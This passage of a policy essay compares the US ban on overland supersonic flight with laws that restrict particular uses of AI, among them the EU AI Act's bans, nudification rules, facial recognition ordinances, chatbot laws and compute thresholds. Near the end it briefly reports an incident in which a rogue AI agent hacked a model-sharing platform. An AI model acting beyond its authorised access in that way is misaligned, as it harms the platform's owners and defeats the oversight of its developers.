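Takeoff and landing noise is a larger omission, since it affects the same neighborhoods many times a day. ICCT (2019) describes aircraft noise as a serious risk to public health and cites research linking it to disturbed sleep. The FAA said in its 30 June press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), that it would propose a separate rule for this noise later in the year. It says it will consider the airport noise standard that ICAO's environmental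 committee has recommended for supersonic aircraft from 1 January 2029. The FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify a supersonic airliner until its airport rule exists, so lifting the speed limit will not by itself bring such aircraft to American airports.

The environmental groups' main concern is the fuel that supersonic aircraft burn. Earthjustice and the Sierra Club filed joint comments on 14 August urging the FAA to keep the ban. Earthjustice says that supersonic aircraft use seven to nine times as much fuel as regular planes, and that their exhaust warms the climate and harms people's lungs and hearts. The fuel figure matches the one in ICCT's *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035* (2022), which is per seat and kilometer. A supersonic airliner would carry far fewer people than a large ordinary jet, so it would not burn seven times as much fuel per aircraft. The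 ratio for Concorde was about three in the 1970s, and one reason for the larger gap now is that ordinary jets have become much more efficient.

The groups also say that booms disturb people and wildlife for tens of miles on either side of the flight path. That is true of an aircraft like Concorde, but the proposal would not permit such a boom, and a flight that met the limit would produce at most a faint rumble. The groups' main argument on noise is therefore that the FAA has not shown that 0.11 psf is low enough or that operators will stay below it.

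Their climate argument applies however quiet the aircraft are, since an airline could meet the 0.11 psf limit on every flight and still burn several times as much fuel per passenger as its competitors. The 2022 ICCT study also suggests that the boom rule affects how much fuel supersonic aircraft would burn in total. It projects that, in all but the most optimistic case, airlines could not run them profitably if they had to obey restrictions over land or use e-kerosene, a synthetic fuel made with electricity. With both noise and climate limits, the potential market in 2035 shrinks by 95 to 100 percent. If that is right, allowing supersonic flight over land would help cause the emissions, because many of the aircraft would not otherwise exist.

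The boom limit is still not the right place to control emissions. The law behind the proposal concerns noise and sonic booms, and a speed limit was never a sensible climate policy, since it did not restrict how much fuel Concorde burned over the ocean. A fuel tax or an emissions standard would apply to every route. But repealing the ban removes an accidental restraint on emissions, and the FAA is not proposing a replacement.

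The FAA has not studied it either. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of major decisions unless the decision belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect. The FAA placed the proposal in such a category and said it anticipated no environmental impacts. This is plausible for the noise of flights at Mach cutoff, but for emissions it is hard to reconcile with the agency's statement that the rule will help to create a new supersonic industry.

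The FAA took another step of this kind on 24 August by adopting an Air Force exclusion, according to the law firm DLA Piper's note *FAA adopts Air Force categorical exclusion for high-altitude supersonic flight testing* (2026). The agency expects to use the exclusion when companies apply for special flight authorizations. The exclusion covers supersonic tests above 30,000 feet over land, and above 10,000 feet over water if the aircraft is more than 15 nautical miles from shore. Flights at those heights can send a full boom to the ground, so the agency may now approve noisy tests with less environmental review.

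The FAA also could not estimate what operators would spend on Mach cutoff flights, because nobody has yet run an airline service that way. It had no figures for the routes, seat numbers, fares or profits that might result from the rule, and could calculate only the savings on permit paperwork. Its case for the rule therefore rests on an unmeasured benefit to travelers and manufacturers, and its case for the limit rests on an unmeasured tolerance of the noise.

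### Congress and the current status

A separate bill in Congress, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act (H.R. 3410), has sponsors from both parties and passed the House on 24 March 2026, according to the news site OKDiario. It would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights without a special authorization as long as no sonic boom reaches the ground, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). As of July, the Senate had not acted on it.

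The bill and the proposal have nearly the same aim, but the bill would be harder to reverse. A later administration could restore the speed limit by regulation, while only Congress could repeal a statute. The bill would not settle the dispute over measurement. Microphones can detect some pressure change under almost any supersonic flight, so the FAA would still have to decide how large a change counts as a boom. It would need a threshold such as 0.11 psf, and the same experts would ask how the FAA chose it.

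The public comment period on the FAA's proposal closed on 17 August 2026. Ten days later the agency had not issued a final rule, according to de Vries, and no airline had permission to fly supersonic over the United States. The FAA aims to finish both the boom rule and the airport noise rule by the middle of 2027.

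## Why was the ban obeyed?

No airline seems to have flown faster than sound over the United States since 1973. There also seems to be no public record of the FAA fining a civil operator for doing so. The ban is easy to enforce, and it forbids something that few people can do or want to do. Either could explain why it has no known offenders.

### How a violation would have come to light

Ordinary airliners cannot exceed Mach 1 in level flight, so very few civil aircraft could break the rule. British Airways and Air France had 14 Concordes between them. The others were mostly test aircraft and a few privately owned retired fighters. Pilots needed licenses, owners had to register their aircraft, and foreign airlines needed the government's permission to serve American airports.

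Permission to land in the United States was worth more to an airline than any time saved by flying supersonic over land. In 1976 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey tried to keep Concorde out of Kennedy Airport, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Supersonic Passenger Flights*. A court struck down the Port Authority's ban because the federal government had already approved limited Concorde flights, but it let the airport impose a curfew from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The airlines had needed a court ruling to land in New York, so they had good reason not to provoke the FAA.

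Air traffic controllers would also have noticed Concorde breaking the ban at Mach 2, when it covered about 1,300 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of an ordinary jet. A small violation would have been harder to spot because radar shows speed over the ground, not the Mach number. An aircraft at Mach 1.05 flying into a 67-mile-per-hour headwind crosses the ground about as fast as an ordinary jet at Mach 0.85 with a tailwind of the same strength. The flight data recorder would show the difference, but someone would have to suspect a violation before checking it. Airlines had little reason to fly just above Mach 1, however, because drag is high there and aircraft designed to go faster pass through that range quickly.

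The boom would have alerted the public to a violation. If one in a thousand of the 13 million people under a coast-to-coast flight had called the FAA, it would have received 13,000 complaints. Callers could not have said whose aircraft it was, since fighters make booms about as strong as Concorde's. But investigators could have identified it from radar records and airline schedules, which government engineers used to trace faint secondary booms in New England to Concordes far offshore.

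The lack of known penalties is only weak evidence that nobody broke the ban. Under rules in the eCFR, the FAA can close a minor case with an administrative action instead of legal enforcement. It also settles many penalty cases, sometimes without establishing that anyone broke a rule. A flight that briefly exceeded Mach 1 might therefore have left no public record. A supersonic airline flight across several states would almost certainly have made the news, so it is reasonable to conclude that the airlines obeyed. It is much less clear how the FAA would have handled an operator determined to break the ban.

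The proposed limit on the boom itself would be harder to police, because the crew and most people on the ground probably would not notice if a boom were 0.2 psf instead of the permitted 0.11. The FAA is considering whether to make operators identify their weather source, the model they use to predict the boom, and how they will keep the aircraft below the highest safe speed. Enforcement would then depend largely on checking the operator's calculations. Residents would be less useful as witnesses, although a violation too faint to notice would do them little harm.

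### Why other countries did not have to copy the rule

Concorde's makers had trouble finding countries that would accept its sonic boom. In 1970 a British minister told Parliament that no member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had agreed to supersonic corridors over its territory. Six were considering bans, at least over populated areas, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. In 1972 another minister knew of no country that had passed a ban, though a few intended to (Hansard, 1972). In June 1975, seven months before passenger service began, Britain was still negotiating with all the countries concerned (Hansard, 1975).

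Many countries eventually refused to allow supersonic flights over their territory. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that Concorde was barred from nearly half its planned routes. Japanese law still prohibits "extremely high speed flights" over densely populated areas and near airports without specific permission.

Some governments had reasons besides noise to refuse Concorde. India would not let it cross Indian territory in the late 1970s, which blocked the direct route from Bahrain to Singapore. According to the travel site Mainly Miles (2024), the negotiations concerned more access to London's Heathrow airport for Air India, including the right to carry passengers onward across the Atlantic. Malaysia complained about booms over the Strait of Malacca, and the Singapore service stopped on 13 December 1977 after three return flights, though it later resumed. Malaysia was also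 seeking traffic rights at Heathrow, according to Heritage Concorde, a site on the aircraft's history. These refusals are poor evidence of what Indians or Malaysians on the ground would have tolerated.

In its 2026 proposal, the FAA says that other aviation authorities "have not adopted regulations for supersonic overland flight". That is hard to reconcile with Japan's law, unless the FAA means that no other authority has set a noise standard for such flights. Britain, which helped build Concorde, was still considering its position in 2024. Its regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, had asked for comments on a ban on supersonic flight over land, according to AEF (2024), an aviation and environment campaign group that supported a ban.

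The ban protected Americans from sonic booms whatever other countries decided. Each country controls its own airspace, and most of a boom lands within about 30 miles of the flight path, so people in Ohio would not have heard Concorde if India had let it fly supersonic there. The ban also applied equally to American and foreign aircraft, so it gave foreign airlines no advantage on routes inside the United States.

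National rules were enough to control sonic booms except near coasts and borders, and the FAA's 1978 rule covered the coasts. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, needed international rules because a release anywhere thins the layer for everyone. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, credits protest with some influence on the national bans of the late 1970s and on the stricter international rules that followed from 1990.

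Foreign rules did affect whether anyone would build the aircraft. The Congressional Research Service thought manufacturers were unlikely to produce supersonic airliners until the United States and other countries had similar standards. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that one country's rules can stop progress in an industry, because innovation depends on a few places that are hard to recreate elsewhere. Supersonic flight only partly supports this argument. Britain and France went on building Concorde after the United States had proposed its ban, though the ban could keep American towns quiet without stopping them.

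### The military exemption

The ban did not cover military aircraft, although the Congressional Research Service gives 1 to 2 pounds per square foot as the typical sonic boom overpressure for both fighters and Concorde. Fighters can therefore legally expose people near training ranges to booms similar to those the FAA prohibits from airliners.

Congress could have extended the FAA's authority to military aircraft but did not. The armed forces' own limits keep most booms over thinly populated land, but this means the armed forces decide how much of their own noise residents must accept.

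The military exemption also makes the ban weaker evidence that governments will restrain themselves. Supersonic speed has obvious military value, and the United States gave up none of it to reduce noise. It restricted only flights whose main benefit was a shorter trip for a small number of passengers. The ban therefore shows that a government can limit a commercial use of a technology while continuing its own, but not that it would accept the same limit on something it considers necessary for defense.

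The boundary between civil and military flights is not entirely clear. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that manufacturers and other civilian organizations generally sought exceptions to test military aircraft types. But none of the four permits on the FAA's list was for a military type. Manufacturers may have made most of these test flights under military authority, which the FAA's rule did not cover.

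### How strong was the temptation?

Obeying a ban shows restraint only if someone had a strong reason to break it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* offers a way to test this. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm to others. It has investigated three, listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

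| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles to cool the climate | Global organizations and large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 |

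Supersonic flight is not among them, nor is it on AI Impacts' longer list of plausible cases, which includes airships and fracking. That list is not meant to be complete, so AI Impacts did not necessarily consider supersonic flight and reject it.

The value at stake in the supersonic ban was probably smaller than in any of the three cases. On generous assumptions, the passengers on a coast-to-coast supersonic flight would together have paid up to $65,000 for the time they saved. Eight such flights a day would have been worth about $190 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the extra fuel. About five equally busy routes would together have reached the bottom of the range for nuclear power, but few domestic routes are long enough for a supersonic airliner to be worthwhile.

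AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest doubt about its own cases is whether anyone could have captured the value. A company that builds a nuclear plant, for example, is not paid for the cleaner air. The value of overland supersonic flight was smaller, but the temptation was clearer in this respect because an airline could have collected that value directly from passengers through its fares.

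Demand for Concorde was weak even over the oceans, where the ban did not apply. Technologies also often stop improving without any ban. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 18 plateaus in 11 measures of performance, averaging 21 years. The record for the highest altitude reached by people stood from 1970 until at least 2023, about as long as the ban had lasted. Airliner speed is not one of the 11 measures, but these plateaus show that fifty years without faster airliners is not in itself a sign of restraint.

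In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people often assume an abandoned technology was never viable, when in some cases governments gave it up because of risks, treaties or public pressure. The essay lists dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies, including nuclear-powered aircraft, which failed because of both risk and cost. It does not discuss supersonic airliners.

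Maas identifies several features that seem to have made restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to a payoff, no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. The American supersonic airliner of the 1960s had most of them. It needed about a billion dollars of public money before it could carry a passenger, the government controlled the program, and the public disliked the boom. Supersonic business jets fit less well because they could have been a profitable first product, and from about 2000 the ban may have held back jets that people would have bought.

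The FAA's 1970 proposal to ban supersonic flight over the country was one sign of real restraint, because the agency was also directing the American supersonic airliner program. AI Impacts suggests that regulators can block valuable technologies partly because they are blamed for bad approvals and get little credit for good ones, but the FAA was not in that position. However, the agency believed the aircraft could make a profit without flying supersonic over the country, so it did not think it was giving up much.

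The ban is therefore weak evidence that a government can hold back something many people badly want, but better evidence of what makes a limit on use easy to apply.

### Six conditions

The case suggests six conditions under which a government can limit a use of a technology while keeping the technology legal. The ban met most of them, though some only in part.

1. The harm falls on others. The ban met this condition almost completely. The passengers chose the trip and did not hear the boom, while the far larger number of people under the flight path had no say in it.

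2. The harm can be measured. The ban met this only in part, because the FAA could measure a boom's pressure but had no agreed limit on annoyance. Newer research measures the effects better. Aeschbach, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the acceptability of sonic booms*, a study for the German Environment Agency, had 37 healthy people spend three nights in a sleep laboratory. On two of the nights they played 40 simulated booms, either from a quiet-boom aircraft or from the same kind of aircraft flying at Mach cutoff. The quiet booms disturbed sleep and caused more annoyance than the Mach cutoff sounds, but the researchers detected no difference in blood pressure. A regulator would still have to decide which of these effects to count and how much of each to allow.

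3. Someone can trace the harm to its source. The ban largely met this condition, because few aircraft could make a boom and radar recorded where they were. The weak points were faint secondary booms and military booms, which people on the ground could not tell from civil ones.

4. The harm occurs at the moment and place of use. This was true of nearly every boom, apart from those that reached the coast from aircraft offshore. A supersonic aircraft parked in a hangar disturbs nobody, so the FAA could safely leave building and owning one legal.

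5. The harm is limited and ends when the use ends. The ban met this condition almost completely for noise. If the FAA had allowed too much noise, it could have stopped the flights, and people would have suffered some lost sleep and annoyance in the meantime. The harm also grew roughly in step with the number of flights. AI Impacts says this has been true of most past technologies but may not be true of AI, where a single powerful system might endanger the whole world. The condition does not hold for the carbon dioxide that supersonic aircraft emit, which stays in the atmosphere.

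6. The users are few and visible. The ban met this condition completely, but partly by luck, because far fewer supersonic airliners entered service than the FAA had forecast. A larger fleet would still have belonged mostly to licensed airlines on published schedules. Several hundred business jets with private owners would have been harder to supervise, though each would still have had a registration number and appeared on radar.

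## Which AI rules already restrict particular uses?

Several governments already ban or limit particular uses of AI while keeping the technology legal, much as the FAA did with supersonic aircraft. The longest list of such rules is in the European Union's general AI law, the AI Act. In the United States, Congress and some states and cities have passed narrower rules.

### The EU's prohibited practices

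Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025. Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025), a guide from a company that sells AI compliance software, lists them. They are, in brief:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, disabled people or disadvantaged people
- social scoring that leads to disproportionately bad treatment
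- predicting from a personal profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

Most of these rules forbid a practice regardless of its result, as the Mach 1 limit does. An employer generally may not use AI to read workers' emotions, even if it harms no worker. The bans on manipulation and social scoring depend on how much harm follows, but the Act gives no figure for "significant" or "disproportionate".

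The Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and to organizations in the EU that use them. It also covers foreign suppliers and users if the system's output is used in the EU, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It exempts scientific research, testing before a product reaches the market, and systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Free and open-source systems are exempt from most of the Act but not from Article 5.

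The police rule is the closest to the supersonic ban in form. It forbids the police to use real-time identification in public places but does not forbid companies to sell them the equipment, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). Its exceptions are much wider than the FAA's test permits, however. The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* lets police use the technology against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

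Most of the other bans cover selling a system as well as using it. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, all but three prohibitions on law enforcement rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. That power extends to what companies may sell, which helps explain why the bans cover sales.

The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The prohibitions had taken effect eighteen months earlier.

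### The ban on "nudification" apps

In 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The EU then added two bans to Article 5 of its AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

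In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Many of these links did not involve an actual fake image. The sites hosted manipulated images of eight members, and pages about 22 members offered a nudification tool next to a biography or portrait. The earlier EU rules applied only after the harm had occurred, relied on victims to report it, and put their strongest duties on the largest platforms, though most of the material was on small sites.

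Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, called it an "outright ban" in the European Parliament press release *AI Act*. The legal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is more conditional. It forbids companies from supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. It also forbids them from supplying a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical modification, unless they have built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

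The EU rule is a plain ban on apps designed to undress people without their consent. It is closer to a performance standard for general image generators, because companies may choose their own filters as long as they work well enough. But the EU has not set a numerical limit comparable to the FAA's proposed 0.11 psf, so regulators will have to judge how many failures are too many.

The ban also does not cover cartoonish images, virtual fitting rooms that leave intimate parts covered, medical images made with the patient's consent, or edits to the background of an existing nude photo. Companies may still develop image models that can produce nudity, and the authorities may use the banned systems to investigate child abuse.

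The FAA restricted the person flying the aircraft rather than the manufacturer, whereas the AI Act's nudification ban falls mainly on suppliers. The Act regulates users as "deployers", a definition that excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo may therefore break criminal law but does not break this ban. Focusing on suppliers makes sense because there are far fewer of them than users.

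Even suppliers have been hard to regulate. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement for reliable proof of consent.

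The investigators also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it over its content, and six returned a nude version for free. The investigators avoided real photos for ethical reasons, so they could not tell whether the sites would have rejected a real woman's picture. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process photos or a legal way to test them with donated pictures of real people.

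A single day is too short to judge the ban, but national enforcement systems are also incomplete. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one of the ten sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. In that article, Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compares a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

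The FAA had an easier task, since Concorde's operators were two national airlines that needed access to American airports. A nudification site needs no such access, but it depends on larger companies. Mantzarlis found sites using services from Cloudflare and Google, and an advertisement on Meta for the platform behind one of them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the ban's first day the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

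Pressure on these companies could work like the FAA's 1978 rule, which used access to airports to control flights outside the agency's airspace. It would work less well against the models themselves. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, run and alter. If a hosting company drops such a site, the operator can set up the same model elsewhere.

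In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but says that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing Article 5. It also objects that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. An American company could likewise sell a supersonic jet for use abroad, but its boom would not have been heard in the US, whereas a fake image made in another country can reach the victim's neighbors within minutes.

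### The Take It Down Act

The United States addressed the same harm by restricting publication of the images instead of the tools that make them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. For images of adults, the offender must have intended or caused harm, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

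Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Email services and internet access providers are exempt, as are authorized investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

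Like the FAA, Congress left the technology legal and restricted what people do with it. But the supersonic ban prevented the boom, while the removal duty starts only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it. Shultz and colleagues criticize EU law for the same weakness, although they consider the 48-hour deadline an improvement on European rules that set none. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expect platforms to delete lawful material because platforms have only two days to check a complaint and face no penalty for removing too much.

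### Police facial recognition

San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition in May 2019. Oakland, Boston and other cities followed. Supporters of the bans feared mass surveillance and false matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a store's security video.

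San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, restricted their own use of facial recognition, whereas the FAA's supersonic flight rule left out the armed forces. San Francisco's ordinance does not bind shops, landlords or federal agencies. Portland also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Baltimore's 2021 ordinance bound businesses and residents but exempted the police. It expired at the end of 2022, as its council had scheduled.

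San Francisco's ban, like the Mach 1 limit, covered some harmless uses. Within months the city had to amend the ordinance so that employees could keep phones that unlock with facial recognition.

Police have found ways around city bans on facial recognition. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post's *These cities bar facial recognition tech* that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other agencies to run searches for them, and that Austin officers had received results at least 13 times. A city's ban doesn't stop a neighboring department from running a search and emailing the result, whereas airlines had no comparable way around the FAA's ban on overland supersonic flight.

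Some governments soon loosened their bans on facial recognition. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Politico reported in 2023 that police there had made about 20 requests over most of a year, which led to one arrest. Virginia prohibited most local police use in 2021 and lifted the prohibition a year later. Its new law requires software to find at least 98 percent of true matches in federal tests, with minimal differences between racial groups.

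Virginia moved from a ban to a performance standard in one year, while the FAA took 53 years to propose a similar change for supersonic flight. Virginia was faster partly because a federal laboratory was already testing facial recognition software, which gave the state a ready measure of performance. Police departments also wanted the technology and were well placed to ask for it, whereas few people missed supersonic flights. The 98 percent figure is still a proxy, because it measures how the software performs on test photos, and a detective can make a wrongful arrest by trusting one bad match from a very accurate program.

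### Therapy and companion chatbots

In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy with clients or making treatment decisions. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, though they may use AI for administrative and supporting work. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

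The Illinois law is meant to protect people in distress from bad advice, but whether it applies depends heavily on how a company presents its product. Someone who describes their depression to a general-purpose assistant may have much the same conversation as they would with a "therapy bot", even though the company has not offered therapy. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by changing the product's label without making the conversation any safer.

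New York and California have regulated companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, without banning them. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California has had similar rules since January 2026, with additional protections for minors. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but exempts customer service bots and many video game characters from its rules.

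These laws followed lawsuits by bereaved families. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months, killed himself. From July 2027 California will require operators to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. These reports will show how active the safeguards are, but not how many people they helped.

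### Bans, limits and exemptions

| Rule | What it restricts | Form | Treatment of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic rule | Civil flight above Mach 1 over the country | Ban, with test permits | Exempts the military |
| EU police biometrics rule | Real-time identification in public places | Ban on use, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats | Binds the police, exempts national security |
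| EU nudification ban | Systems that make sexual images without consent | Ban on tools made for this, safeguards for others | Exempts the military and national security |
| Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent | Crime, plus removal within 48 hours | Exempts authorized investigations |
| San Francisco ordinance | Facial recognition by city departments | Ban | Binds only the city |
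| Virginia's 2022 law | Facial recognition by local police | Accuracy standard | Binds the police |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy by AI | Ban, with a role for licensed professionals | Mainly concerns private providers |
| New York and California companion laws | The behavior of companion chatbots | Required safeguards | Mainly concern private companies |

The strictest limits on government use of AI came from cities, and some of those lasted the least time. The police were organized and had a reason to seek repeal. The EU wrote exceptions for police into its rules from the start. The supersonic rule avoided a similar conflict by exempting the military, which may have helped it last.

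### Rules for models and for companies

Other laws apply to an AI model whatever people use it for. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of models above this compute threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. From 2 August 2026 the EU could demand access to such models, but its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

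The United States has relied more on informal pressure. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it does not create one.

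The closest aviation equivalent to a model-based restriction is the certificate that a new aircraft type needs before an airline can use it. The FAA publishes its noise limits and test procedures, but in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. A developer therefore could not know in advance what requirements its model had to meet. In 1973, a commenter made the same complaint about the FAA's permits.

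Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the case for model-based rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute roughly tracks a model's abilities, that developers can calculate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it. They recommend using it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer examination. Compute is thus a proxy for a model's abilities, as the Mach number in the overland flight ban is a proxy for sonic booms.

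Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controls on models can prevent misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that whether a persuasive email is marketing or phishing depends on what the user does with it, and the model has no information about that. They therefore think defenses work better where attacks arrive, such as in email filters and browsers. They also warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

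Their argument supports rules on use, but they put more weight on making society resilient than on listing forbidden uses. The argument also works better for phishing than for nudification, because a system that turns any uploaded photo into a nude has a fairly clear purpose, and victims have nothing like an email filter to protect them. The EU's decision to act against suppliers seems right for nudification, even though the harm comes from a particular use.

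Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they suggest that duties should begin when a company's annual spending on AI research passes a high threshold, such as $1 billion. They argue that compute thresholds become outdated quickly because developers keep improving models without more training compute. They also think rules on use would burden many ordinary businesses and still miss risks inside the developer, such as poor security or dangerous behavior during testing. Governments already supervise banks as whole firms rather than loan by loan.

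An incident in July 2026 supports their point about testing. Stan reports that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, days before the EU gained its new powers. A rule aimed at customers would not have covered the hack, because no customer was involved. A spending threshold can miss a small company that adapts an open-weight model, such as a nudification site, because the company can spend far less than the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines the two triggers. Its basic duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its stricter duties apply to those that also earn more than $500 million a year.

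### Access tiers

Some AI companies now decide for themselves who may use their models' strongest abilities. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the general public, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

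Checking who is asking a model for help is a private version of the FAA's special flight authorization. A security researcher and a thief may ask for the same code, and an identity check can distinguish them when a filter on the text cannot.

The FAA, however, publishes the conditions of its permits and earns nothing by granting them. Anthropic sets its own conditions and sells access to those it approves, which gives it a reason to approve applicants readily. It also has a reason to be careful, since a serious misuse would damage its reputation and invite regulation. Its decisions bind only its own customers, so someone it turns away can try a competitor or download an open-weight model, whereas a pilot refused by the FAA had no other agency to ask.

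## Can the harms of AI be measured well enough to set limits?

Of the six conditions that made the supersonic ban workable, two matter most for setting a numerical limit. Someone must be able to measure the harm and trace it to its source. For a sonic boom, a microphone measures the pressure at the surface, radar shows which aircraft was overhead, and the FAA has proposed a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot. Few AI laws contain a comparable number for harm. The difficulty of setting one depends on the harm, and the evidence is very different for sexual images, cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs.

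### Sexual images made without consent

The best counts of AI harms come from a single episode. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photos, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, each estimated how many were sexual.

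| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share judged sexual | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. The center used a small OpenAI model for the job. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, that model scored 95 percent on a test that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

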